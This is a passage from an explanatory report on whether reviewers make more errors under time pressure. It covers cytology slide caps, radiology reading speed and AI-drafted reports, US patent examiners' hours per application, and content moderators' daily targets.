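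Comparisons between published studies also suggest that accuracy falls at high workloads. A review by Renshaw and colleagues, which Elsheikh summarises in the 2015 article, compared imaging with manual screening at different workloads. Between 60 and 103 slides a day, screeners consistently found more high-grade lesions with the imaging device than by hand. Above 103, the advantage disappeared. The laboratories differ in more than speed, but the result makes it less likely that the findings of the two longitudinal studies were a fluke. There is reasonable evidence that accuracy falls somewhere above 100 slides a day, but only weak evidence on how far it falls.

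By the 2010 counting method, the Indianapolis screeners went from about 66 slide equivalents a day to about 83, and those in the second study went from about 67 to about 79. Even the faster paces were well below the legal cap of 100.

### Fifty-three seconds

Elsheikh's task force calculated how long a screener can spend looking at cells under the 200-slide limit. Screening 200 slides in eight hours allows 144 seconds per slide. Picking up and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds, and checking the patient's details and entering the result in the laboratory's computer takes another 43. That leaves 53 seconds for the 22 selected fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

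| Slides per day | Seconds per slide | Handling and records | Left for the fields | Per field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 91 | 53 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 192 | 91 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 288 | 91 | 197 | 9.0 |

At 200 slides a day, the nominal time per slide is 144 seconds, of which at most 53 can be effective review time. The other 91 seconds hardly change with pace, so working faster almost entirely reduces the time spent looking at the slide. Going from 100 slides a day to 200 halves the nominal time but cuts the time for the fields by nearly three quarters. These figures leave no time for breaks. With seven hours of screening in the day, 200 slides would leave 35 seconds each for the fields, or 1.6 seconds per field.

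The trials behind the device limits and the two longitudinal studies left out most of the computer work. At the Indianapolis laboratory, checking patient details normally took about a minute per slide, but the researchers excused the three screeners from it. Screening 118 slides in an ordinary working day would have left them even less time to look at each one than they had in the study.

Measured times support the task force's complaint. *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening* (2016) timed each step as 11 screeners worked through 550 consecutive slides. Slides that needed only the selected fields reviewed took 3.0 minutes on average, more than the 2.4 that the counting method allows. Screeners spent about 60% of the time on tasks away from the microscope. Reviewing the fields took an average of 95 seconds across all slides, nearly twice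 the 53 seconds available at the legal maximum. Slides that also needed full review took 5.6 minutes, less than the 7.2 allowed. When ten people each screened the same 20 slides in a second part of the study, nearly every fields-only review exceeded the allowance. At 3.0 minutes per slide, a screener working without a break would finish 160 slides in eight hours.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also timed 102 screeners. Gutierrez reports that the median time for slides examined entirely by hand was close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the cap, but that allowing the 75th-percentile time per slide could require a lower cap. If some slides take much longer than usual, the average time will exceed the median, and a workday planned around the median will be too short. As in factory inspection, these timings also don't show what people would have caught with more time.

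Gutierrez also outlined a proposal to give each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would update from the screener's performance over the previous two to four weeks. If performance means speed, a screener who hurried would earn a higher cap. The proposal would keep the weights within a range taken from the timing data, which would reduce that incentive but not remove it.

The task force published its recommendations in September 2011, and the main US cytology societies endorsed them. It advised at most seven hours of Pap screening a day and an average of no more than 70 slides by the FDA's count. It also advised a full manual review of at least 15% of slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. In a laboratory that fully reviews one slide in five, 100 actual slides count as 70, because the 20 that get a full review count as one and a half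 each and the other 80 as half each. The limit of 70 is an average for the whole laboratory, so individual screeners may exceed it. It lies between the usual and the accelerated paces of the two longitudinal studies, whose data permit little more precision. The minimum for full reviews matters as much as the average, since doing fewer of them is the easiest way to go faster.

Most laboratories already worked well below the device limits. Elsheikh presents a survey of 31 laboratories with 312 screeners, in which no hospital laboratory averaged more than 100 slides a day and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. Large commercial laboratories, which may have had the strongest reasons to go faster, hardly took part. A cap set far above normal practice restrains only the fastest laboratories, and the rest may take it as a sign that they have room to speed up. Some laboratories had begun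 to give screeners individual "productivity expectations", which they distinguished from quotas, but the Indianapolis screeners treated the expectation they received as a quota.

### AI-selected cells and New York's proposal

The federal cap is still 100 slides a day, and the same counting method applies to newer devices. Hologic's Genius system scans the whole slide, uses an AI model to pick out the cells most likely to matter, and shows them in a gallery of up to 30 main images beside a picture of the complete sample. Each case reviewed this way counts as half a slide, according to the FDA's decision summary, *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* (DEN210035). A screener may therefore review up to 200 cases a day, at an average of 144 seconds each. A case counts as 1.5 slides if the screener also examines the full glass slide.

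In Hologic's trial, the same reviewers caught 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with the system and 74.0% when they examined the glass slides by hand. With the system, they also wrongly flagged more slides as high-grade lesions or cancers (5.2% against 2.8%). At one of the four laboratories, however, the catch rate fell from 87.4% by hand to 77.5% with the system.

Hologic also recorded how long 12 screeners took over each case. The FDA found little relationship between a screener's median time and their accuracy. One screener with a median of 46 seconds caught 92.3% of abnormal slides and passed 93.8% of normal ones. Another, with a median of 148 seconds, caught 98.0% of abnormal slides but passed only 72.6% of normal ones. These results suggest that a skilled person can work quickly when the images are well chosen.

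The trial's results are much weaker evidence of what happens when a laboratory requires screeners to work fast. The 12 screeners set their own pace, and the better ones may have needed less time, as the better chip inspectors did in the IBM experiments. They fitted the trial around other work, so nobody was trying to complete 200 cases in a day. Between 31% and 39% of the slides were abnormal, compared with about 10% in the Indianapolis laboratory's ordinary work.

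States may set stricter limits than the federal one, and New York is considering whether to give up its own. Its current standard allows a screener 80 gynecologic slides in 24 hours, or 100 slides in total if the rest are of other kinds. A laboratory director may approve up to 96 gynecologic slides for an experienced screener with a documented record of accuracy. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the gynecologic limit from 80 to 100 and deleting the standard on exceptions, which the higher limit would make unnecessary. Under the new wording, a screener could reach the maximum only by examining slides for eight hours, excluding breaks and other duties. The existing guidance already calculates the limit from those hours. Under the proposal, someone who spends 6.5 hours a day at the microscope could therefore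 examine 81 gynecologic slides instead of 65.

The change would also remove a safeguard. New York screeners must now show good results before they can screen more than 80 slides. Under the proposal, the general limit would be 100, and laboratories would have to decide whom to hold below it. Laboratories would still have to assess each screener at least every six months, and every three months during the first year with an imaging device. But federal rules contain a similar duty, and Bredt estimated that nearly every screener ended up at the maximum.

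State law would permit the increase. The New York State Senate's *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (2024) sets no slide limit and requires only that the state's standards be at least as strict as the federal ones. The New York State Department of Health took comments on the proposal until 4 September 2026. In late November, its *Laboratory Standards* page still listed the proposal as open for comment and the February 2026 pathology standards as current, so the limit of 80 appears to remain in force. New York adopted other laboratory regulations on 2 September, but the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory, does not mention slide limits in its summary of them.

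## Do radiologists miss more when they read faster?

Radiologists probably do miss more when they have to read faster than usual, although the best experiment had only five participants. Naturally quick radiologists do not seem less accurate than their slower colleagues. The United States has no radiology equivalent of the 100-slide cap in cytology, and no professional standard for how long to spend on a scan.

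Lawyers have nevertheless begun to use reading time as evidence. ACR Bulletin (2020), the magazine of the American College of Radiology, describes a Florida case in which a radiologist allegedly missed bleeding inside the skull of a 64-year-old man, who later died. The plaintiff's attorney obtained keystroke records showing that the radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 CT images, or just over half a second each. The parties settled for $2 million, so no jury decided whether the radiologist had read too fast.

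Time per image is a poor measure of how carefully radiologists read. They scroll through a CT scan as a continuous sequence, and a scanner can divide the same body part into a few thick slices or many thin ones. *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (2022), a review in *Radiology*, estimates that a typical workload in private practice equals about 34 abdominal CT scans a day, with 679 images each. If breaks and interruptions take 90 minutes of a seven-hour day, that leaves 0.86 seconds per image. Reading an image in under a second therefore seems to be normal, though that doesn't mean it is safe.

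### Reading at double speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of pace directly in a 2015 pilot study. They selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a teaching hospital and sorted them into four levels of difficulty. They established how long each of five fully qualified radiologists usually took per report, then randomly assigned each one 12 scans to read at normal speed and 12 others, of similar difficulty, to read twice as fast.

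The five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed (P = .032). Four did worse at double speed, and one did better.

With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. As in the cytology studies, the P value doesn't account for how few radiologists took part. If pace made no difference and each radiologist was equally likely to do better or worse, there would still be a nearly 1 in 5 chance that at least four of the five did worse.

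Still, the researchers set the pace and assigned the scans, so the result isn't distorted by radiologists spending longer on harder cases, as a comparison of hospital logs might be. The experiment shows what can happen when radiologists halve their own usual time, but not whether one who normally takes five minutes misses more than a colleague who normally takes ten. The faster radiologist may have more practice with that kind of scan, and would have to read it in two and a half minutes to be hurrying as much as the participants were. The experiment also doesn't show at what pace between normal and double speed the extra misses begin, or whether reading more slowly than usual would prevent any misses. A count of misses alone also can't show whether the radiologists became worse at telling abnormal scans from normal ones or more willing to call a scan normal.

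Laboratory studies of chest X-rays suggest that the effect depends heavily on how obvious the abnormality is. According to *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, readers missed more cancers when they saw a film for a second or less than when they had at least four seconds, but in some experiments four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. They almost always noticed obvious cancers, even in a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. The IBM chip inspectors showed a similar pattern. A CT scan has hundreds of images, so these times can't be used to set a minimum reading time for CT.

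### Naturally fast readers and experienced readers

Muroff and Berlin reviewed the literature in 2019 and found no credible link between how fast radiologists read and how accurate they are. They also complained that many studies had few readers and few scans. They concluded that speed does not influence accuracy, which goes further than their evidence, because comparing fast readers with slow ones does not test the effect of hurrying. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises the competing explanations. Specialists may be both faster and more accurate on the scans they trained for, while pressure to produce more may make people overlook things.

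The time a radiologist spends on one case, the number of cases in a shift and the number in a year or a career are different measures, but people often confuse them when arguing about workload. A radiologist can read more cases in a shift without hurrying, by working longer or taking fewer breaks. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year has a large annual volume, but over 220 working days that is only about 23 a day.

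At least in mammography, radiologists who read more cases a year tend to read them better. *Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee, 2013) describes a test in which Rawashdeh and colleagues gave 116 radiologists the same 60 cases, 20 of them with cancer. Those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year scored worse than those who read between 1,000 and 5,000. Radiologists with more years of experience scored worse if they read fewer than 1,000 a year, but better if they read more than 5,000. Practice is a likely reason, but clinics may also send more mammograms to people who are already good at reading them.

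Several countries set a minimum number of mammograms that a reader must interpret each year. In 2013 the minimum was 490 in the United States, 2,000 in Australia and most of Canada, and 5,000 in the United Kingdom. These minimums are meant to keep readers in practice, and they do not determine how long a reader spends on each case. The mammography results do not justify a heavier daily list.

### Errors on busy shifts

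Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, compared 564 CT and MRI examinations that contained a diagnostic error with 1,019 that did not, matched by radiologist and type of examination. The examinations with errors came from busier shifts, averaging 50.0 examinations compared with 45.4, but the radiologists spent longer on them, an average of 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8.

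The longer times probably don't mean that slow reading causes errors. Ivanovic and colleagues counted the minutes since the radiologist finished the previous report, so their measure includes phone calls and breaks. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that they pointed to interruptions and complex examinations, since a hard case takes longer and is easier to get wrong. The association with time became statistically significant only after they adjusted for shift volume and other factors. One likely reason is that the gaps between reports are all shorter on a busy shift, which hides the extra minutes a hard case takes.

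Some other comparisons overstate the danger of busy shifts. According to Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*, a related analysis found that shifts with an error averaged 46.58 examinations and shifts without one averaged 34.09. But a shift with more examinations has more chances for an error. Suppose half of all shifts have 20 examinations and half have 60, and every examination carries the same small risk. The busier shifts then produce three times as many errors. Shifts with an error average about 50 examinations and the others about 40, even though being busy has not raised the risk of error per examination.

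*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (2018) covers 2.9 million examinations at a company that reads scans remotely. The company's radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour on shifts with errors and 11 on the rest. In *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, Allegretto describes Dutch research in which radiologists had worked 21% harder than their own average on days when they made an error on a CT scan. Both results are also affected by the extra chances for error on busy days. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill but doesn't solve this problem.

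Error rates per examination avoid the problem. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, calculated them from 643 errors detected at one US academic centre between 2014 and 2020:

| Examinations in the shift | Detected errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

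The last group was small, so its lower rate means little. When the researchers divided the shifts differently, those with 19 examinations or fewer had the lowest rate, 1.34. The rate at 67–90 examinations was 2.26 times as high, which is 126% higher, not 226% as the researchers state. They also estimate that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could reduce errors by 57%. Going from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a 43% reduction, and the limit would achieve that only if shift volume itself caused the difference.

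It is uncertain whether radiologists miss more when they read faster. Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cut-off points that best separated high from low error rates in their data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. They did not adjust for other differences between quiet and busy shifts, and the shifts lasted between 6 and 12 hours, so 26 examinations could mean about two an hour or more than four. However, they suspect that busy shifts contain more simple scans, which would make their figures understate the effect. Error rates rose steadily up to 90 examinations, which is reasonable evidence that heavy shifts are worse but doesn't establish a particular limit.

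### The dispute over workload limits

Ivanovic and colleagues want to limit neuroradiologists to between 19 and 26 examinations per nine-hour shift, or 2.1 to 2.9 an hour. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. Its Japanese counterpart recommended at most four in 2022. The proposed American limit is stricter than either, except for complex scans in Britain. The researchers argue that high error rates on busy shifts are hard to justify when departments could organise the work differently. Their own department has started by reducing the most extreme workloads without adding shifts.

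*Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, co-written by the same Berlin as the 2019 review, argues that present evidence does not justify limits. It accepts that heavier workloads and faster reading will almost certainly reduce accuracy at some point, but argues that nobody knows where that point is and that it must vary with the radiologist, the type of scan and the setting. A single limit, it argues, would hold back people who read quickly and well. Slowing people down may not help either. In one laboratory search task it had no apparent effect on errors, and the findings that trainee radiologists added late in a search were more often false than true.

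They also warn that a poorly founded limit could harm patients by leaving scans unread. If ten radiologists each read 40 scans a day, a cap of 26 would leave 140 of the 400 scans for others to read, and the department would need 16 radiologists to keep up. They cite New York's 80-hour limit on the working week of trainee doctors as a caution. The head of the commission behind it later wrote that he had worked out the figure on his porch by "informal reasoning", and a meta-analysis of such restrictions found no uniform benefit to patient safety.

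The warning about backlogs is sound, and any cap on workloads needs enough staff to prevent them. The lack of a known threshold is a weaker reason to leave workloads alone, because nobody based the existing ones on evidence about accuracy either. The per-examination error rates, published two years after the review, strengthen the case for reducing the heaviest shifts first. Measuring how each radiologist's accuracy changes with speed, as the review proposes, would help answer the remaining questions.

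### Reading with AI drafts and triage

AI tools can shorten reading times without anyone telling radiologists to hurry. Some draft the report for the radiologist to edit, while triage tools move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts of X-ray reports in live care at a 12-hospital system. Average time per X-ray fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half from before the tool arrived, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of 11,980 reports written with AI and 16 of 11,980 written without it. With counts this small, the true correction rate with AI could be anywhere from roughly half to twice the rate without it, and corrections don't include errors that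 nobody noticed.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested this more directly by putting deliberate errors in half of the simulated AI drafts given to readers. With the drafts, time per chest CT fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and there was no significant difference in clinically significant errors. But the experiment had only three readers and 20 scans, so it could have missed a sizeable increase in errors.

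Better AI drafts may improve both speed and accuracy. A systematic review from November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, describes an experiment in which AI drafts cut reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Radiologists' sensitivity to one sign, a widened central chest, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports less favourable results from a prospective study of four commercial tools. Some radiologists saved 6 to 17 seconds per case, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

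Radiologists may also read faster as they come to trust the AI tool that drafts their reports. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers a 2025 experiment with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays. During the experiment, reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts that radiologists accepted unedited rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers wrote that this did not necessarily affect diagnostic accuracy. Either practice with the software or less careful checking could produce these figures.

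Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) reported the largest time saving in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. Eight radiologists in Singapore wrote reports on 1,054 chest X-rays unaided and, after a four-week gap, did so again with AI triage and a tool that built reports from the AI's findings. Median time per film fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for films the AI classed as normal. The median wait for critical films, counted from the start of the reporting session, fell from 563 to 19 minutes. The researchers did not assess diagnostic accuracy.

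Sridharan and colleagues note, as indirect evidence of vigilance, that the radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases. Removing findings protects against false alarms, but radiologists have to add a finding when the AI misses an abnormality. They did so in only 3.1% of cases, and without an independent diagnosis for each film, there is no way to tell whether they should have done so more often.

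Films on which the AI finds nothing deserve the most attention, because radiologists save time on them. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* summarises a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which average reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for films without AI findings and hardly changed for the rest.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, July 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms. The AI missed an abnormality on 14 of them and gave a false alarm on another 14. When the AI wrongly gave no alert, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of abnormalities they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time. The shorter looks may have caused the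 misses, or the radiologists may have stopped looking because they had already accepted the AI's answer. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the mammograms by design, so the experiment measures the harm from a false reassurance, not how often one occurs in a clinic.

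## Do officials approve more when they are given less time per case?

US patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time for each one, and the additional patents seem to be of lower quality. This is some of the best evidence on review time because it comes from following thousands of the same examiners as their time per application shrank. Other officials may refuse more when rushed, if refusing takes less work than approving.

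A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), compares them with the invention, and writes an approval or a rejection. If the applicant disputes a rejection, the examiner answers the arguments. All of this takes 19 hours on average, far longer than a moderator has for a video, but one examiner told consultants the office hired in 2010 that it was "not enough time to do a proper job".

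### Why approval is the default

The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot find and write down a reason to refuse it must grant the patent.

Some reasons for rejecting a patent application take much more work to establish than others. To reject an invention as not new, the examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to find several documents that each cover part of it, then explain why a skilled person would have thought of combining them. An examiner who runs out of time before finishing this has to approve the application, even if it looks doubtful.

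### Following examiners through promotions

The patent office sets the hours per application by technical field and pay grade. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%, on the reasoning that better examiners work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to estimate how time per application affects approvals. They matched 1.4 million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012 to staff records for about 9,000 examiners. The journal version, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), draws the same conclusions.

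Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones could mislead, since people who like to grant patents may stay longer or win promotion more often. The researchers therefore compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, using a model of the form

chance of a grant = examiner effect + year effect + grade effect + experience effect.

The examiner effect controls for any lasting tendency an examiner has to be strict or lenient. Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, especially at the higher grades, so the model can separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group largely at random, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better inventions.

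| Pay grade | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Hours per application, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
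| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall. As their time per application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 19 percentage points, or by 11 after adjusting for experience. In a smaller group followed from GS-7 to GS-14, the rate rose by 9 points.

The rise in grant rates at promotion fits better with examiners having less time than with their being less supervised. At the last two steps in the table, examiners gain authority to sign decisions themselves, which could make them careless, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such authority. From GS-12 upwards, grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again if the examiner stayed at the new grade. Examiners in their ninth year or later at GS-14 had grant rates about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Supervision would explain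 this pattern only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again, whereas examiners who lose time at a promotion could learn to manage with less.

Applications were assigned less randomly at the lowest grades. The share from large companies, which an examiner cannot influence, rose by about 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-11 and then hardly changed, so the results from GS-11 upwards are more reliable. Among examiners followed from GS-11 to GS-14, the hours allowed per application fell by a third and the grant rate rose by 13 percentage points, before any adjustment for experience.

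### Less searching and weaker patents

The records also give some evidence of how examiners saved time. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of their rejections that were based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 45%. The share of prior-art references that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4.0 points, from an average of 55%. Both changes are in the expected direction but small compared with the rise in grants, and both measures are crude. The obviousness measure doesn't account for how much of an application each rejection covered. The reference measure includes only granted patents, and it also falls when applicants supply more references.

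A rise in grants alone does not prove that examiners made more mistakes, since junior examiners with plenty of time may refuse too many applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked whether the patents were later renewed. Owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, and they tend to let worthless ones lapse. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight, than patents the same examiners had granted at GS-7. The researchers argued that the additional patents must be below average, because adding them lowered the average.

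The fall at eight years is too large for this argument to explain. By the study's estimates, the extra patents would make up only about a quarter of those a GS-14 examiner grants. Even if their owners renewed none of them, the overall renewal rate could fall by at most about 26 points. Hurried examination may also have weakened the other patents, or the model may not have fully separated the effect of promotion from other changes over time. Renewal also measures commercial value, which is a poor guide to whether a patent is legally valid.

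Estimates of the number of extra patents vary as well. The working paper calculated that giving every examiner GS-7 hours would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a brief based on the same researchers' work, puts the number at about 40,000.

Others dispute that quick approvals show poor work. In *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, Wilson-deGrazia (2019), who did much of the research while working at the patent office, and two co-authors found that experienced examiners increasingly negotiate changes to an application with the applicant. This mostly explains why these examiners approve more applications in the first round of examination. The finding is a good reason not to treat every fast approval as rubber-stamping. It is a weaker explanation for the rise in the overall grant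 rate, which includes patents approved in later rounds. Wilson-deGrazia also reports that examination quality differed between junior and GS-14 examiners.

### Drug patents and the European comparison

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, used a better measure of mistakes, which was whether the European patent office refused an application that the US office approved. Drug companies that apply for a US patent usually apply for the same one in Europe, where the legal standards are similar but examiners have more time and work in teams. A US patent is therefore more likely to be invalid if the European office refused the same application.

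The study separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or the way a patient takes it. Examiners can search chemical structures quickly, and the rules for judging them are fairly clear. Secondary features need a wider search and more judgment, so a shortage of time should harm the review of those patents more.

The share of an examiner's granted secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points from the year before the examiner's promotion to the year after, from an average of 86%. The standard error was 2.1 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. For patents on active ingredients, the share fell by only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, though that sample had just 162 observations.

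The decline began at the promotion, lasted several quarters and had largely disappeared by the end of the year. GS-14 examiners, who had been promoted three times since GS-11, did about 10 points worse than GS-11 examiners, which is roughly the immediate effect of one promotion. Examiners may therefore partly adapt to having less time per case, in which case the lasting harm from a cut is smaller than the harm in the first months.

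A separate change supports the view that time itself matters. In February 2010 the office gave examiners at every grade two more hours per application. The European office then allowed a larger share of the secondary patents these examiners granted, but the share did not change for patents on active ingredients. Differences in pay, supervision or ambition after a promotion cannot explain this result.

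These comparisons cover only patents that US examiners granted, so they don't show how many good applications hurried examiners refused. According to the law-review site Jotwell, applicants were no more likely to appeal within the patent office when the examiner who refused them had been short of time. Appeals are an imperfect sign of wrongful refusal, but this suggests that hurried examiners were more inclined to approve, as the hurried chip inspectors at IBM were.

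### Which answer is easiest?

When officials have less time per case, they tend to give the answer they do not have to justify. For patent examiners, that is usually approval. Where refusal is the easier answer, as when doctors sign insurers' automated denials, less time should lead to more refusals.

The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the decisions of US immigration judges, and many of the people who appeal face deportation. In 2002, to reduce a backlog, the Justice Department made single members responsible for most appeals and let them uphold more decisions without writing an opinion. Overturning a decision still required written reasons. Immigrants won a much smaller share of their appeals afterwards. But the reform also reduced the number of Board members, so the change in outcomes may partly reflect which members remained, which makes this weaker evidence about time than the patent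 studies.

Patent examiners do not always approve more applications when they hurry. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, studied the patent office's two-week quota periods. Before 2011, examiners completed many first-round reviews on the last day of a period. They approved those applications far less often than others, at a rate 60% to 100% lower relative to the average. Many of the rejections were poorly reasoned, and applicants easily overcame them. Examiners could correct a bad rejection in the next round, but an approval was final. Some may also have saved borderline cases for the last day, which would explain part of the difference.

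The easiest decision therefore depends on the stage of the process. At the end of a quota period, an examiner can write a weak rejection and gain more time. Once the time for the whole application has run out, the examiner needs a sound reason to keep refusing it, so approval becomes easier. To predict a quota's effect, an organisation needs to know what each decision requires of the reviewer and whether the reviewer can correct it later.

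The timing of a quota also matters. In 2011 the office kept the two-week quota but added bonuses that depended on how many days examiners took. Reviews on the last day of the quota period fell by about half, and the excess of rejections on those days almost disappeared. Applications moved through the office faster, and a comparison with European decisions showed no loss of accuracy. Part of the harm had come from work piling up before the deadline, and the office could reduce that pile-up without allowing more hours per application.

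### Would more time pay for itself?

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) argued against spending much more on examination. Few patents lead to a lawsuit or a licence, so he thought it cheaper to let the courts examine the few that matter. According to The Hamilton Project, he assumed that doubling examination time would reduce patent litigation by only 10%.

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million a year and save $904 million. They also expected 44% fewer patents to end up in lawsuits. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* breaks the $904 million into $491 million from fewer lawsuits, $112 million from fewer challenges before the office's own appeal board, and $301 million from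 shorter examinations.

The savings on lawsuits and appeals total $603 million, which does not cover the proposal's cost. The proposal breaks even only if about a fifth of the predicted savings from shorter examinations also appear. Those predicted savings rest on an estimate that examiners with twice the time would need 0.56 fewer rounds per application, partly because they would issue fewer hasty rejections. The 2011 bonuses may already have achieved some of this reduction.

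Jotwell also cautions that the effects of promotion may not predict what happens when every examiner gets more time, and that the office might not find enough additional examiners of similar quality. The $660 million figure may also be too low, since the office budgets nearly $3 billion for its patent programmes. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the wider harm of invalid patents, such as higher prices and obstacles to later inventors.

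Gene Quinn, a patent attorney and the founder of IPWatchdog, objects to the patent office trying to remove "bad patents". He told IPWatchdog that about 90% of patents are never litigated, commercialised or licensed, and that examiners cannot be expected to find the best prior art. He argued that a patent that cost twice as much to obtain would fare no better against a $1 million legal challenge, and warned that weakening patents drives inventors and investment abroad. Still, he said he had no problem with giving examiners more time. His point about prior art is a fair argument against expecting perfection, but more time can be worth paying for even if examiners still miss a great deal. His objection that the office already struggles to hire and keep good people is harder to answer.

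If the USPTO doubled the time per application without hiring, it would decide about half as many applications. It already has a long queue, and *USPTO puts pendency, backlog in its crosshairs with new initiatives* (Ritti, November 2025) reported that the office's recent changes were meant to shorten the wait for a first decision.

Giving more time only to the applications where it helps most would cost much less. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50% more time for secondary drug patents would cost $20 million a year and save $32 million in litigation (95% confidence interval $4 million to $47 million). Cheaper generic drugs would also reach the market sooner, which they estimate is worth $3.9 billion to buyers. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to drug companies, and the gain from more people getting the drugs is only about $90 million. Lower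 profits could also discourage research. A year of stricter examination might mean 0.15 to 1.1 fewer new drugs, depending on how strongly companies respond. If it meant 1.1 fewer, the loss would cancel the buyers' gain if each missing drug would have been worth $3.5 billion to society after research costs.

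## What do quotas do to content moderators and data annotators?

Many content moderators have less than half a minute for each post, whereas patent examiners have hours for each application. Nearly all the evidence on how this affects moderators is testimony. They say they have no time to think, but no published study appears to show how working moderators' error rates change with the time they spend per item. Data annotators, who label the examples that developers use to train and test AI models, work under similar pressure, but researchers have run experiments on how pay and speed affect their labels.

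### Moderators' targets

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that team leaders at a Facebook contractor in Dublin set daily "game plans" for the number of items each moderator should process. Christopher Gray, who started there in 2017, said he got through 1,000 items in a shift when the queue backed up. Facebook replied that its contractors do not enforce quotas and that they encourage reviewers to take as much time as they need.

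A moderator can be under much the same pressure without a formal quota. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes a Phoenix moderator, given the pseudonym Miguel, who had no quota but had to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. He reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. His total reviewing time was therefore at most 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, so dividing his shift by the number of posts would greatly overstate how long he looked at each one.

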